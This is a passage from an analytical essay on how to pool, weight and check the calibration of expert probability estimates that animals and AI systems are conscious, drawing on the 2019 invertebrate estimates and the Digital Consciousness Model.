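Waldhorn, the only one of the three assessors who gave no numbers, supplies nearly all of the pooled mean for both the worm and sea hares. Waldhorn's "probably no", once converted to a number, contributes 7.5 of the 7.8 percentage points in the worm's mean. For sea hares, Waldhorn's "possibly no" has a midpoint of 42.5% and contributes a third of that, or 14.2 points. Hurford's 5% adds 1.7 points and Davis's estimate adds at most about 0.3, which gives the published mean of 16%. The midpoints only approximate the means of the clipped curves that Duffy used, but the error is tiny because less than 0.2% of the curve for "probably no" lies below zero.

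Hurford's figure for the worm, "less than 2%", is only an upper limit, so Duffy had to choose a number for it. The published median implies that this number was about 0.5% or lower. Half of the simulated credences for the worm are at or below 0.5%, and each assessor supplied a third of them. Almost none of Waldhorn's can be that low, and Davis's make up at most a third of the total, so at least half of Hurford's must also be at or below 0.5%.

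The next table compares the pooling rules. Davis's entries, and Hurford's for the worm, are estimates that fit Duffy's published means and medians.

| | *C. elegans* | Sea hares | Fruit flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | 0.4% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Hurford | 0.5% | 5% | 30% |
| Waldhorn (midpoint) | 22.5% | 42.5% | 77.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.8% | 16% | 42.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 5.5% | 42% |
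| Median | 0.5% | 5% | 30% |

The highest result is only 1.4 times the lowest for fruit flies, but about 16 times the lowest for the worm. The worm's geometric mean also depends on what Davis meant by "approximately 0%". If Davis's entry were one in a million instead of 0.4%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.8% to 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change.

The pooled medians have a different weakness. For sea hares and fruit flies, they are little more than Hurford's own opinion. Hurford's range is only 4.5% to 5.5% for sea hares and 27% to 33% for fruit flies. The narrowness of these ranges doesn't affect the pooled means. But Hurford's figures for both animals lie between the other two assessors' figures, so the middle of the mixture falls inside Hurford's range, and the published medians are 5% and 30.9%. Hurford had not claimed that kind of precision, and had written in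 the essay by Waldhorn and colleagues that there was no particular reason to think the figures well calibrated.

Duffy noticed that the mixture had three peaks, so the results did not resemble any standard curve. Duffy decided against merging the five sets of markers into one overall model. The peaks also show that the mixture's spread comes mostly from disagreement between people. The spread doesn't measure how much any of them would change their estimates after reading more studies.

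Which figure to use depends on why the assessors disagree. If one of the three has the right credence and nobody can tell which, the pooled credence is the arithmetic mean of their figures, each weighted by the chance that its assessor is right. This mean is also the correct figure for calculating an expected number of conscious worms. If the three figures are instead imperfect estimates of what the same evidence supports, the median or the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of a single bad estimate.

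The second description fits the worm better, because the three assessors worked from the same table of evidence and Waldhorn never gave the 22.5% figure. But that doesn't justify ignoring the high figure. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that 22.5% is the right credence, and otherwise accepts about 0.45%, should have a credence of about 1.6%. That is a fifth of Duffy's mean but three times the median.

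The pool also gives no weight to the views of the team's fourth member, Jason Schukraft, who declined to give estimates.

### New evidence and the order of pooling

Suppose a new experiment finds a trait in *C. elegans* that is ten times as common in conscious animals as in others, and all three assessors accept that ratio. They could update their own credences and then pool them, or pool first and then update the pooled credence.

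| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% | 46% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |

The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether shared evidence is applied before or after the assessors' odds are combined, because multiplying everyone's odds by 10 multiplies their geometric mean by 10. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The median also has it when the number of assessors is odd, since a shared likelihood ratio never changes their order, but the arithmetic mean of probabilities does not. An online comment, *Why do you choose an arithmetic mean for aggregating these estimates?*, gives three reasons to average log odds by default: this property, the way Bayes' rule works, and better results in practice.

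Updating the assessors' weights along with their credences fixes the arithmetic mean. If the assessors are rival hypotheses about the right credence, the finding supports Waldhorn's, because a trait that is common in conscious animals is less surprising to someone who already gave the worm a 22.5% chance of being conscious. The finding is about three times as probable on Waldhorn's figure as on either of the others, so Bayes' rule raises Waldhorn's weight from 33% to 59%. The weighted average of the updated credences is then 46%, the same as from pooling the credences before updating. Leaving the weights unchanged gives the 28%.

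### Assessors who share evidence

None of these rules can produce a figure outside the range of the assessors' answers, but the right figure is sometimes outside it. Suppose two people start with a prior of 10% that an animal is conscious. Each then learns of a different, independent finding with a likelihood ratio of 3, and both arrive at 25%. Someone who knew both findings would multiply the prior odds by 9 and arrive at 50%. If the two people had learned of the same finding, the right figure would still be 25%.

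Forecasting researchers correct for this by extremizing, which means moving a pooled probability further from 50%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) proposes raising the geometric mean of the odds to a power, *a*, which is the rule's only adjustable parameter. Setting *a* to 1 leaves the mean unchanged, and a higher value makes it more extreme. The paper tests the rule on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

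*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) compared several ways of correcting forecasts for systematic errors and averaging them. Correcting each person's forecasts before averaging the log odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging, and beat simple averaging on 86% of the problems.

Extremizing makes sense when the assessors know different things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) attributes differences between forecasts to the information people have and how they use it, and tries to explain from this when a more extreme average is justified. Davis, Waldhorn and Hurford had different priors and interpretations but the same evidence, so agreement among them would have added little new evidence. Setting a to 2 would cut the geometric mean for *C. elegans* from 1.8% to about 0.03%, as though each of them had studied the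 worm independently and found separate reasons for doubt.

Another problem with using this method for consciousness is that the correction moves figures away from 50%, whereas independent evidence should move them away from the shared prior. In the example with two findings, both people had raised their credence from 10% to 25%, and the correct answer was 50%. Setting a to 2 would instead lower the pooled figure from 25% back to the 10% prior. If assessors share a prior and have independent evidence, they should multiply the prior odds by each person's likelihood ratio. This requires everyone to state their prior, which only Hurford did.

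Researchers normally choose the value of *a* by checking forecasts against what happened, but nobody can check whether a worm is conscious. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities (2012)* reports the prevailing view that simple averages usually do better than more complex models, which need a lot of training data. With three assessors and no known answers, there is no basis for any value of *a* other than 1.

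### When two assessors both say "likely"

When people informally combine several assessments, they treat words differently from numbers. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) ran eight studies with 7,334 participants. People usually averaged two advisers' numerical forecasts, but when both advisers said that an event was "likely", people more often concluded that it was "very likely", as if each forecast were another reason to expect the event.

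In one scenario in *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022), people heard two forecasts of the chance that a stock's price would rise. When both forecasts were 60% to 69%, most people settled on 60% to 69%. When both were "rather likely", many chose "quite likely" or even "very likely". People also kept to 30% to 39% after hearing it twice, but moved down towards "quite unlikely" after hearing "rather unlikely" twice.

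In their own experiments, Teigen and colleagues found that the direction of the shift doesn't depend on whether the probability is high or low, and they emphasise the phrase's directionality instead. If this applies to judgements about animal consciousness, two assessors who both call consciousness in sea hares "a small possibility" could raise readers' credence, while two who both call it "unlikely" could lower it, even if all four mean 20%.

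The reason for the difference between words and numbers is unclear. According to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, the researchers tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any of them. It seems unlikely that people thought a second verbal forecast contained more new information than a second number. Strueder and Windschitl studied whether people take the independence of their advisers into account. They note that earlier research, mostly with numerical forecasts, had found that people often do not.

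Whether to count forecasts or average them depends on the evidence behind them, not on whether they are verbal. Suppose two assessors each give 60%. If they have the same evidence, the combined probability is 60%. If they share a prior but have independent evidence, the combined probability depends on that prior.

| Shared prior | Correct credence after two independent assessments of 60% |
|---|---|
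| 1/6 | 92% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 36% |

In the first row, each assessor's evidence raises the odds from 1/5 to 3/2, a likelihood ratio of 7.5. Applying that ratio twice to the starting odds gives about 11 to 1. In the last row, each assessor started at 80% and found evidence against consciousness, so together they should be less confident than either is alone. People who count "likely" twice are right to raise their probability only if both assessors started with a lower credence and have at least partly separate evidence.

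Reviews of animal sentience rarely meet the second condition. The two London School of Economics reviews of 2021 and 2022 both describe the evidence for true crabs as "strong", but they used the same criteria and much of the same research. A reader who moves from "strong" to "very strong" after seeing both counts many of the same experiments twice. This mistake is especially easy to make with phrases about strength of evidence, because two separate bodies of strong evidence would be stronger together than either is alone.

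### Weights for theories

The Digital Consciousness Model combines its stances in a step that Shiller and colleagues describe as non-Bayesian. The model applies Bayes' rule within each stance, but the evidence does not change the stances' weights.

Equal weights give each stance 7.7%. For the expert weights, 13 people rated the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10. The average ratings ranged from 1.69 for field mechanisms to 5.92 for computational analogy. Dividing each average by the sum of the averages gives weights from 3.0% to 10.7%.

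Shiller and colleagues attribute the close agreement between the two sets of results to the diversity of expert opinion. The way they averaged the ratings also contributes, because it hides how sharply individuals disagreed. One expert rated biological analogy 9 out of 10 and computational analogy 0, while another rated them 0 and 10. If each expert's ratings were used separately, biological analogy would have a weight of 25% for the first expert and 0% for the second. LLMs do very badly on biological analogy, so readers would learn more from a separate result for each expert than from the average.

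The field mechanisms stance kept a weight of 3% even though five of the 13 experts rated it 0. A geometric mean of the ratings would have had the opposite fault, because a single 0 reduces a stance's weight to zero. Only global workspace theory, the higher-order stance, cognitive complexity and embodied agency would have kept any weight.

A plausibility rating isn't a probability, either. If the stances are rival theories, the probabilities of all 13 can't add up to more than 100%. One expert gave five of them 9 out of 10, which makes sense if "plausible" means worth taking seriously but not if it means 90% likely. Turning ratings into weights also assumes that a stance rated 8 is twice as probable as one rated 4. Like Waldhorn's categories, the ratings may show only the order, not how far apart the stances are.

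Some people would weight theories far more unequally. A comment on the model, posted under the heading *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration*, observes that people usually give every model at least a tenth of its equal share, which would be about 0.8% with 13 stances. An expert who considers a theory nearly impossible might want to give it a weight of one in a million, which a scale from 0 to 10 cannot express.

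The weights also depend on how finely the team divides the theories. Recurrent processing theory appears as two stances, one about perception and one about feedback loops in general. Neither got a high rating, but together they have 12.9% of the expert weight, more than any single stance. If the team had split global workspace theory into three versions with similar ratings, its total weight would have nearly tripled, even though no one found it more plausible.

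One solution is to divide the weight among families of theories first, and then among the theories in each family. The families could be the levels in the framework of Chandaria and colleagues, who argue that reasonable researchers should spread their credence over several levels. They see this as a formal version of the agnosticism about artificial consciousness that McClelland defends. But an agnostic may refuse to give any probability, whereas someone who assigns credences to all the levels, and accepts what each implies for a system, is committed to a definite average.

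### Should the weights change?

The argument for revising the weights starts from humans, who are known to be conscious. The evidence about humans gives a probability of 0.96 on biological analogy but only 0.60 on the less restrictive version of recurrent processing theory. Shiller and colleagues accept that a low figure for humans may be a reason to doubt a stance. If a theory requires a certain architecture and experts aren't sure that human brains have it, the theory may be wrong.

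Under Bayes' rule, learning that humans are conscious would multiply each stance's weight by the probability it had assigned to human consciousness. With equal starting weights, the recurrent processing stance's share would fall from 7.7% to roughly 5.5%. The change is small because every stance assigned human consciousness a probability above 50%. ELIZA is even less useful as a test, since every stance assigns it a 3% or lower probability of being conscious.

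Certainty that chickens are conscious would change the weights much more. The probability that they are conscious is 0.82 under the embodied agency stance and 0.20 under the higher-order stance, so someone certain of this should increase the weight of the first stance relative to the second by a factor of about four. Shiller and colleagues suggest that people who are confident that mammals and birds are conscious may want to give little or no weight to stances that deny animal consciousness.

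This would also affect the result for AI systems. The two stances most favourable to LLMs, cognitive complexity and person-like, give chickens some of their lowest scores. Suppose there were only two stances, one giving chickens 80% and LLMs 5%, and the other giving chickens 25% and LLMs 55%. With equal weights, the average for LLMs is 30%. If chickens are certainly conscious, the first stance's weight rises to 76% and the average for LLMs falls to 17%, even though there is no new evidence about LLMs.

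Such revisions need care because they can count the same conviction twice. People who are certain that chickens are conscious may be certain because chickens are animals with brains and bodies like ours, in which case they already accept something like the biological analogy stance. The human case has a similar problem. The 13 experts knew that humans are conscious when they rated the stances, so they presumably already gave lower ratings to those that fit humans poorly.

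A low score for humans may also come from a flaw in the model. Shiller and colleagues think that the low scores on some stances mostly reflect a shortage of good indicators. If so, revising the weights would penalise theories that are hard to test with a questionnaire, whether or not they are false.

Revising the weights using only the indicators, without any known cases, would be worse. Suppose two stances both give a feature overwhelming support, but the first rates it overwhelmingly demanding and the second rates its demandingness as neutral. With a prior of 1/6, the first stance implies a 16% chance that a system has the feature, and the second implies 58%. Finding the feature would shift the weights in favour of the second stance by 3.5 to 1. But the stances differ here in how common they take the feature to be among systems that aren't conscious, which a theory of consciousness isn't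 usually meant to predict. Keeping the weights fixed avoids raising a theory's weight because of an incidental assumption.

On balance, fixed weights on theories are the better default for evidence about an AI system, because such evidence rarely tests the theories. But results from experiments designed to test theories of consciousness in humans should change the weights. It is best to show the aggregate results both with and without the stances that give chickens a low probability of consciousness, so that readers can see how much depends on those stances.

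### Theories nobody has thought of

Weights that add up to 100% imply that one of the listed theories is true, but Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete. It leaves out panpsychism, on which consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of the world, and error theories, on which people are mistaken to think that consciousness exists. It also leaves out theories based on quantum effects or on a demanding form of associative learning. A theory such as dualism, on which the mind is not physical, may not imply anything that an indicator could detect.

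Adding some of these theories would have large effects even at low weights. If a version of panpsychism on which every system is conscious had a weight of 1%, no system could have a probability below 1%, and a figure of 0.6% for ELIZA would rise to 1.6%. A weight of 10% on an error theory would cap every probability at 90%, including the one for humans. Anyone certain of their own consciousness would reject that cap and give the error theory no weight.

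The true theory may also be one that nobody has proposed yet. An assessor could reserve some credence for an "Unknown Theory X", but would need to decide what it implies. Suppose the known theories give an AI system an average probability of 10%, and the assessor reserves 20% credence for Theory X. The overall probability is then 8% if Theory X implies that the system is not conscious, about 11% if it leaves the probability at a prior of 1/6, and 28% if it implies that the system is conscious.

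Shiller and colleagues left out such a theory because they had no basis for choosing its weight or its predictions. They mention inventing a random theory for each run of the model by picking some of the features and assigning them random ratings. This would widen the spread of results, but the random theories would use only the features already listed, and an undiscovered theory might depend on something else.

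They also argue that the more general stances already cover many unknown theories. Someone who doesn't know what consciousness requires can still reason that systems similar to humans are more likely to have it, and biological similarity may be the best available guide. This argument is reasonable for animals, which resemble humans in their cells, brains and evolutionary history. It is less helpful for LLMs, which resemble humans in their use of language but not in their bodies. An assessor who relies on biological similarity will put LLMs near the bottom of the scale, and one who relies on conversational similarity much higher. To choose between the two, an assessor already needs a view about the likely content of the unknown theory.

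## Checking calibration when the answer is never revealed

Pooling combines judgements without showing whether any of them is trustworthy. Forecasters usually find out by waiting. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and after enough days can check how often it rained when the forecast was 70%. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 100 unrelated events, with these results:

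| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Hit rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.09 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 52% | 0.186 |

The forecaster is well calibrated at 10% and 90%, but the 30% and 70% forecasts are too far from 50%. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error over all the forecasts, is 0.186. Saying 40% instead of 30%, and 60% instead of 70%, would have lowered it to 0.180.

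Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who said 52% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on these events but would have had a worse score, 0.25, because those forecasts never separate likely events from unlikely ones.

Nobody can draw up such a table for animals or machines, because no later observation settles whether an octopus or a language model was conscious. In the essay by Waldhorn and colleagues, Jason Schukraft argued that strict calibration is "necessarily impossible" here because experience is subjective. Marcus Davis, who gave figures, thought they were unlikely to be well calibrated and said that some of the best guesses were unstable. Peter Hurford was unsure whether the figures fully captured Hurford's own views, but thought they did so more clearly than words would.

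"Necessarily" may be too strong. If scientists one day had a well-tested theory of consciousness, they could score old estimates against it, and the scores would be as reliable as the theory. But even then, the 2019 estimates would be hard to score, because they cover only 18 groups and the answers are connected. Suppose an assessor gives each of ten insects a 30% chance of being conscious, and either all insects are conscious or none are. The share that turn out to be conscious will be 0% or 100%, but neither result would show that 30% was a bad estimate, because the ten forecasts amount to a single forecast.

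### Calibration and transfer

Koch (2026) claims in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* that nobody can currently calibrate probabilities of consciousness in AI, a more limited claim than Schukraft's. To check a likelihood ratio, researchers need cases in which they know both whether a system has the indicator and whether it is conscious. Suppose they examine 1,000 AI systems and find an indicator in 300. The conscious systems could be all of those 300, none of them, or some of the other 700, so the count is compatible with any likelihood ratio.

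Koch separates this from the problem of transfer. Most indicators come from theories developed and tested on humans and other animals, so using them for AI assumes that they correlate with consciousness in machines as they do in animals. Suppose 90% of conscious animals and 10% of non-conscious animals have some trait, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If developers train AI systems to show the trait, 90% of both conscious and non-conscious systems might have it. The ratio for AI would then be 1, and researchers could not discover this even from perfect data about animals.

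Koch cites Michel's argument that researchers don't always need a perfect standard, because they can compare several methods that they partly trust. This has some statistical support. If three tests sort the same systems into two groups, and their errors are independent, researchers can generally use the pattern of agreement to estimate each test's error rates and the size of each group. But the calculation doesn't show which group is conscious, or whether the groups differ in consciousness at all. With humans, researchers can settle that by including people whom everyone accepts as conscious. Koch points out that there are no such cases among AI systems, and no generally accepted contrast class.

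Bayne and colleagues propose starting with consensus cases and moving outwards to less familiar ones, revising confidence in each test as the tests agree or disagree. They don't specify how to measure the distance between one population and the next. Koch suggests comparing what systems are made of, how their parts affect one another and how they change over time, using intermediate cases such as cultured neurons connected to a simulated environment. The case for applying an indicator to AI weakens if the indicator behaves differently as these properties vary. Stability is necessary but not enough, because a stable indicator might still have no connection with consciousness in a machine.

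### Forecasts of experiments

Some parts of an assessment have answers that will eventually be known. The biologist in the earlier example, who was 85% sure that octopuses make motivational trade-offs, could state the probability that a properly controlled experiment will find such a trade-off. Once somebody runs the experiment, the forecast can be scored like any other.

Assessors could also forecast whether existing results will replicate, which matters for evidence like the hermit crab studies with p-values just under 0.05. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that this works even if most of the studies are never repeated. A researcher could ask for beliefs about ten studies and score only those that somebody repeats, since a small chance of being scored is enough to make honest reporting the best strategy. A funder could collect forecasts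 for all the main experiments behind a verdict on crabs and then repeat a random few.

Success at this would show that an assessor judges animal behaviour well, but it would not validate the step from behaviour to consciousness. Suppose two assessors both start with a prior of 1/6. The first believes that 34% of conscious systems and 17% of others have a certain marker, a likelihood ratio of 2. The second puts the figures at 74% and 9%, a ratio of about 8. Both expect to find the marker in 20% of systems, so their forecasts will always score the same. When they find it, the first assessor's credence rises to 29% and the second's to 62%. No number of further forecasts about that marker would show which assessor is right.

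### Predicted changes of mind

The comment on the 2019 essay proposed stating one's expected credence after 1,000 more hours of research and predicting the spread after 2,000 and 5,000 hours. These predictions can also be checked, by comparing them with the assessor's later credences. If an assessor gives 80% ranges for their own later credences about 50 taxa, about 40 of those credences should fall inside the ranges. If only 20 do, the assessor underestimated how much their opinions would change.

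Probability theory adds two further tests. The first requires a present credence to equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later. Anyone who expects to be at 40% next year, on average, should be at 40% now. Hurford's estimates rose for many invertebrates during the 2019 project, and Davis suspected a similar rise for ants, cockroaches, honey bees, fruit flies and octopuses. That doesn't prove that they had started too low, because the increases all came from learning that invertebrate behaviour was more sophisticated than they had expected. That explanation would become less convincing if the estimates rose again in every later project.

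The second test concerns how much a credence moves. Uncertainty is measured by p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the squared changes in credence add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty. An assessor who goes from 50% to 80% and back twice has made four changes of 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.36, but the uncertainty hasn't fallen. This could happen by chance for one taxon, but the same pattern across many taxa would mean that the assessor overreacts to each new paper.

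Both tests need dated records. Schukraft opposed publication but thought that everyone working on invertebrate sentience should periodically write down their estimates to see how they change. Hurford hadn't done this before the project and could only reconstruct the earlier figures. People who are certain that no invertebrate feels anything can pass the tests even if they are wrong, because they can correctly predict that they will never change their minds.

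### Coherence and agreement

An assessor's probabilities can also contradict one another. Suppose someone is 80% confident that fish are conscious, and puts the chance that crabs are conscious at 50% if fish are and 5% if fish aren't. These answers imply a probability for crabs of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%, or 41%. If the same person says 60% when asked only about crabs, at least one of the four numbers must change. Similarly, the probability that at least one insect species is conscious can't be lower than the probability that honey bees are.

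Such tests are easy to run and can catch careless mistakes. But coherence is only internal consistency, as Koch stresses, so someone who gives every non-human animal a zero probability of consciousness passes all of them.

A separate test is to have several people grade the same evidence independently, which shows how much the result depends on who does the grading. Raw agreement can be misleading because assessors sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two assessors grade 50 markers, each records 80% of them as present, and they agree on 40. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is fairly low given that the assessors agreed on 80% of the markers.

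Persistent disagreement between two sets of estimates is evidence of miscalibration, but even high agreement can come from a shared mistake. For *C. elegans*, sea hares and fruit flies, Hurford's figures average about 12%, and Waldhorn's categories, as Duffy converted them, average about 48%. If a gap of that size continued over hundreds of taxa, the true share of conscious taxa could match at most one of the two averages, so at least one set of figures would be miscalibrated, although nobody could tell which.

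The Digital Consciousness Model has had little testing of this kind, because only two experts graded chickens and the team itself graded humans and ELIZA. Shiller and colleagues plan to compare results from different experts, and they suggest checking whether experts' answers about indicators correlate with their prior belief in machine consciousness. This check would be especially useful for the question about preferences, where the answer also depends on whether an expert considers an LLM to be the same one after its instructions change.

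### Experts with a track record

Roger Cooke's classical model, a method from risk analysis, weights experts by their performance on "seed" questions, which have known answers. Experts answer these alongside the questions of interest. For each quantity, they give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. If an expert is well calibrated, then across 20 seed questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value.

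A statistical test then measures how far the actual counts are from 1, 9, 9 and 1, and its p-value becomes the expert's calibration score. Counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 give a score of about 0.6. Counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, typical of ranges that are much too narrow, give about 0.0001. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how informative the ranges are, and experts below a cut-off get no weight. In past applications these weights have usually done better than equal ones, though the advantage shrinks when researchers test them on seed questions they didn't use to set the weights.

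Seed questions are easy to think of for the lower levels of an assessment. Crab specialists could estimate what share of crabs left their shells in an experiment they haven't seen, and AI specialists could predict a model's score on an unfamiliar test. The resulting weights would suit the experts who judged whether LLMs have each indicator, but not those who rated the plausibility of theories of consciousness. A biologist may predict accurately what a crab will do and have no special insight into whether it feels anything, so these weights, too, may not transfer to questions about consciousness.

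Practice on seed questions has the same limit. Hurford, who disclaimed any expertise in thinking probabilistically, could use it to learn how often claims that feel 30% likely come true. That would make Hurford's probabilities reflect uncertainty more accurately in general, but it would not show that Hurford's view of fruit flies is sound.

### Scoring experts against one another

When the correct answers are unavailable, organisers can score each expert by comparing their answers with the other experts'. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such methods. The simplest, output agreement, pays people when their answers match. It began as a game in which two players labelled the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to match by writing just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The method therefore discourages people from sharing what only they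 know.

Proxy scoring compares each answer with a combined one, such as the group's average, which is often more accurate than most individual answers. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide people into groups and reward each group for how close its median is to another group's. Karger and colleagues tested a version of this on 1,284 people recruited online, who made forecasts on ten tasks. Those who were told that they would earn most by predicting the answers of forecasters with excellent records gave significantly more accurate answers than people who had no such incentive. Lehmann describes another experiment, by Atanasov and colleagues, in which proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

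Even so, Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using these methods in science or policy, because the evidence for them is sparse and most are too complicated for participants to understand. Experts can also collude, since their rewards depend only on one another's answers.

These methods work best when each person believes that the combined answer is closer to the truth than their own, which experts on consciousness may not believe. Suppose an expert's credence that crabs are conscious is 5%, and the expert expects the group's average to be 40%. Under squared-error scoring against that average, the expected penalty is 0.1225 for answering 5% and zero for answering 40%. An expert who rejects the theories that most colleagues accept would often be in this position. The experiments also measured accuracy on questions whose answers could be checked, so they don't show that agreement brings people closer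 to the truth when the answers can't be checked. At most, the methods could encourage experts to put more effort into questions about behaviour or architecture.

### Known cases and the Digital Consciousness Model

The remaining approach is to test a method on systems about which nearly everyone agrees. Rethink Priorities planned to do this when it designed the Digital Consciousness Model, and wanted the model to work for animals partly so that the team could compare its results with their intuitions. Modellers normally test a model on data that they held back while building it. Shiller and colleagues explain that this isn't possible for consciousness and list six substitutes:

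1. The results for familiar systems should be plausible.
2. The differences between stances should make sense, so that a stance based on biology favours chickens over LLMs.
3. The probabilities that the model calculates for intermediate features should be plausible.
4. The direction of the evidence shouldn't depend on the prior.
5. Changing the numbers behind phrases such as "strong support" shouldn't reverse the results.
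6. The evidence should point the right way in obvious cases, such as humans and ELIZA.

The fourth and fifth test robustness, and the earlier discussion of priors and coarser scales covered their results. The second mostly confirms that the program works as the team specified. The third is promising because the presence of some features can be checked without relying on a theory of consciousness. If the model gave humans a low probability of selective attention, for example, something would be wrong with the links between indicators and features. The team has left this check for future work.

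The two remaining checks are on familiar systems. Shiller and colleagues consider the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA sensible, and say this gives them more confidence in the results for LLMs. ELIZA was a worthwhile test because people have long been inclined to see a mind in it. A crude measure of human-like behaviour could have given it a high score, but even the "person-like" stance did not.

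But humans and ELIZA reveal little about how to treat a system that resembles humans in some ways and not in others. Consider two invented models that look only at human-like cognition and at having a living body. The first model multiplies the odds by 14 if there is a living body and divides them by 14 if there isn't, and does the same with a factor of 2 for cognition. The second model swaps the two factors. Starting from a prior of 1/6, and treating chickens as lacking human-like cognition and LLMs as having it, they give these results:

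| System | Body counts more | Cognition counts more |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 85% |
| ELIZA | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Chickens | 58% | 3% |
| LLMs | 3% | 58% |

Both models pass the test on humans and ELIZA equally well but disagree completely about LLMs, and the actual stances disagree in much the same way. Chickens could help to choose between the two models, but only for someone who is already sure whether chickens are conscious. The team considers its result for chickens, 0.47 with equal weights, sensible. It concedes that the figure may seem suspiciously low, but explains that some popular theories deny that chickens are conscious. If that reason makes a figure near 50% acceptable, it is hard to say which figure would have counted as a failure, so a check on a known case needs a pass mark set before anyone runs the model.

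Human infants might be a better test. A commenter on *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* proposed running the model on fetuses at three and six months, on newborns, and on infants up to a year old. Newborns have human bodies and brains but can't speak or plan, and fewer people doubt that newborns are conscious than doubt that chickens are. A stance that gave newborns a very low probability would need justification. Whether fetuses are conscious is disputed, but one would still expect the probability not to fall with development.

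A known case also stops being a test once the modellers have used it to adjust the model. In the same discussion, a team member wrote that they had chosen the prior of 1/6 early on and would probably have reconsidered it if the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA had all been very implausible. These cases therefore partly guided how the model was built, so plausible results for them are weaker evidence than success on data held back from the start.

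The same caution applies to the calibration behind the August 2026 article in The Economist. The team's paper doesn't describe that calibration, but it can't have been the kind shown in the forecast table above, because nobody has established that any AI system is conscious. If it consisted of adjusting the model until humans scored high and ELIZA low, those two results would no longer be evidence that the model works.

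### Why humans get only 85%

Most people are practically certain that other humans are conscious, so a probability of only 0.85 looks like a failure. Shiller and colleagues give four explanations for the figure and think only one indicates a worrying weakness.

The first is that the model leaves out introspection. It addresses the narrower question of how confident someone should be that an unfamiliar species is conscious after learning only which indicators it has. This is partly fair, but introspection tells people only about themselves. They infer that others are conscious because others resemble them, and many of the indicators are meant to capture that resemblance. The model also already uses people's knowledge of human consciousness. It defines biological similarity as similarity to biological systems "known to be associated with consciousness", and the computational analogy stance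 is based on resemblance to human information processing. Humans are bound to do well on such measures, so their 0.96 on the biological analogy stance does little to test the model.

The second explanation is the low prior, which accounts for much of the shortfall but can't explain all of it. With a prior of 50%, humans would get a probability of 95%. Given the model's overall likelihood ratio of about 28 for humans, reaching 99% would require a prior of 78%, which would also give LLMs about 60% and ELIZA nearly 10%. With the prior kept at 1/6, reaching 99% would require a likelihood ratio of 495, more than 17 times the actual one.

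The third explanation is that a low score for humans may be a reason to doubt the theory rather than the model. The fourth is that the model lacks some relevant indicators, and the team expects adding them to raise the human score.

The ratios support this last explanation. On the model's scale, finding a single feature that is both overwhelmingly supportive and overwhelmingly demanding has a ratio of 45, so all the model's evidence about humans combined is weaker than one such finding. On the less restrictive version of recurrent processing theory, where humans score 0.60, all the evidence together has a ratio of 7.5. Either that stance has too few indicators or its links are too weak. The first two explanations therefore account for the figure of 0.85 but not for the ratio, which depends on neither introspection nor the prior.

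When a stance has few indicators, its results stay close to the prior for every system, not just humans. Adding indicators might therefore strengthen the evidence about LLMs in either direction. But if the team adds traits because humans have them, the figure for humans will rise whether or not the traits have anything to do with consciousness. It would be safer to derive new indicators from each theory before looking at how humans score.

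### One in twenty or one in a billion

Checks on known cases are least informative at the bottom of the scale, where "very probably no" could mean a probability of one in twenty or one in a billion. In the essay by Waldhorn and colleagues, Davis found it hard to choose a figure for plants, protists and prokaryotes because, if any of them were conscious, more or less everything Davis understood about sentience would be wrong. Davis found no reference class for judging whether the odds of that were one in ten thousand, one in a million or one in a hundred billion, and settled on "approximately zero".

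Even if the answers were known, testing such figures would take a huge number of cases. If an event never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. Showing that a probability is below one in ten thousand therefore takes about 30,000 trials without the event, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. The many plant species don't provide independent trials, because a single mistake about what consciousness requires could make the assessor wrong about all of them.

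An assessor can still estimate a lower limit for the probability that plants are conscious. It is at least the chance that the argument against plant consciousness is mistaken, multiplied by the chance that plants are conscious if that argument is mistaken. Suppose an assessor thinks that one in a thousand arguments this persuasive is mistaken, and that plants would then have a 1% chance of being conscious. The probability is then at least one in 100,000. An assessor who kept the 1% but put the probability at one in a billion would have to claim that no more than one in ten million such arguments is mistaken. Nobody has a record of reasoning about consciousness that could support that claim. The inputs to this calculation are also guesses, but people can discuss how often persuasive arguments are mistaken more easily than they can discuss a probability of one in a billion.

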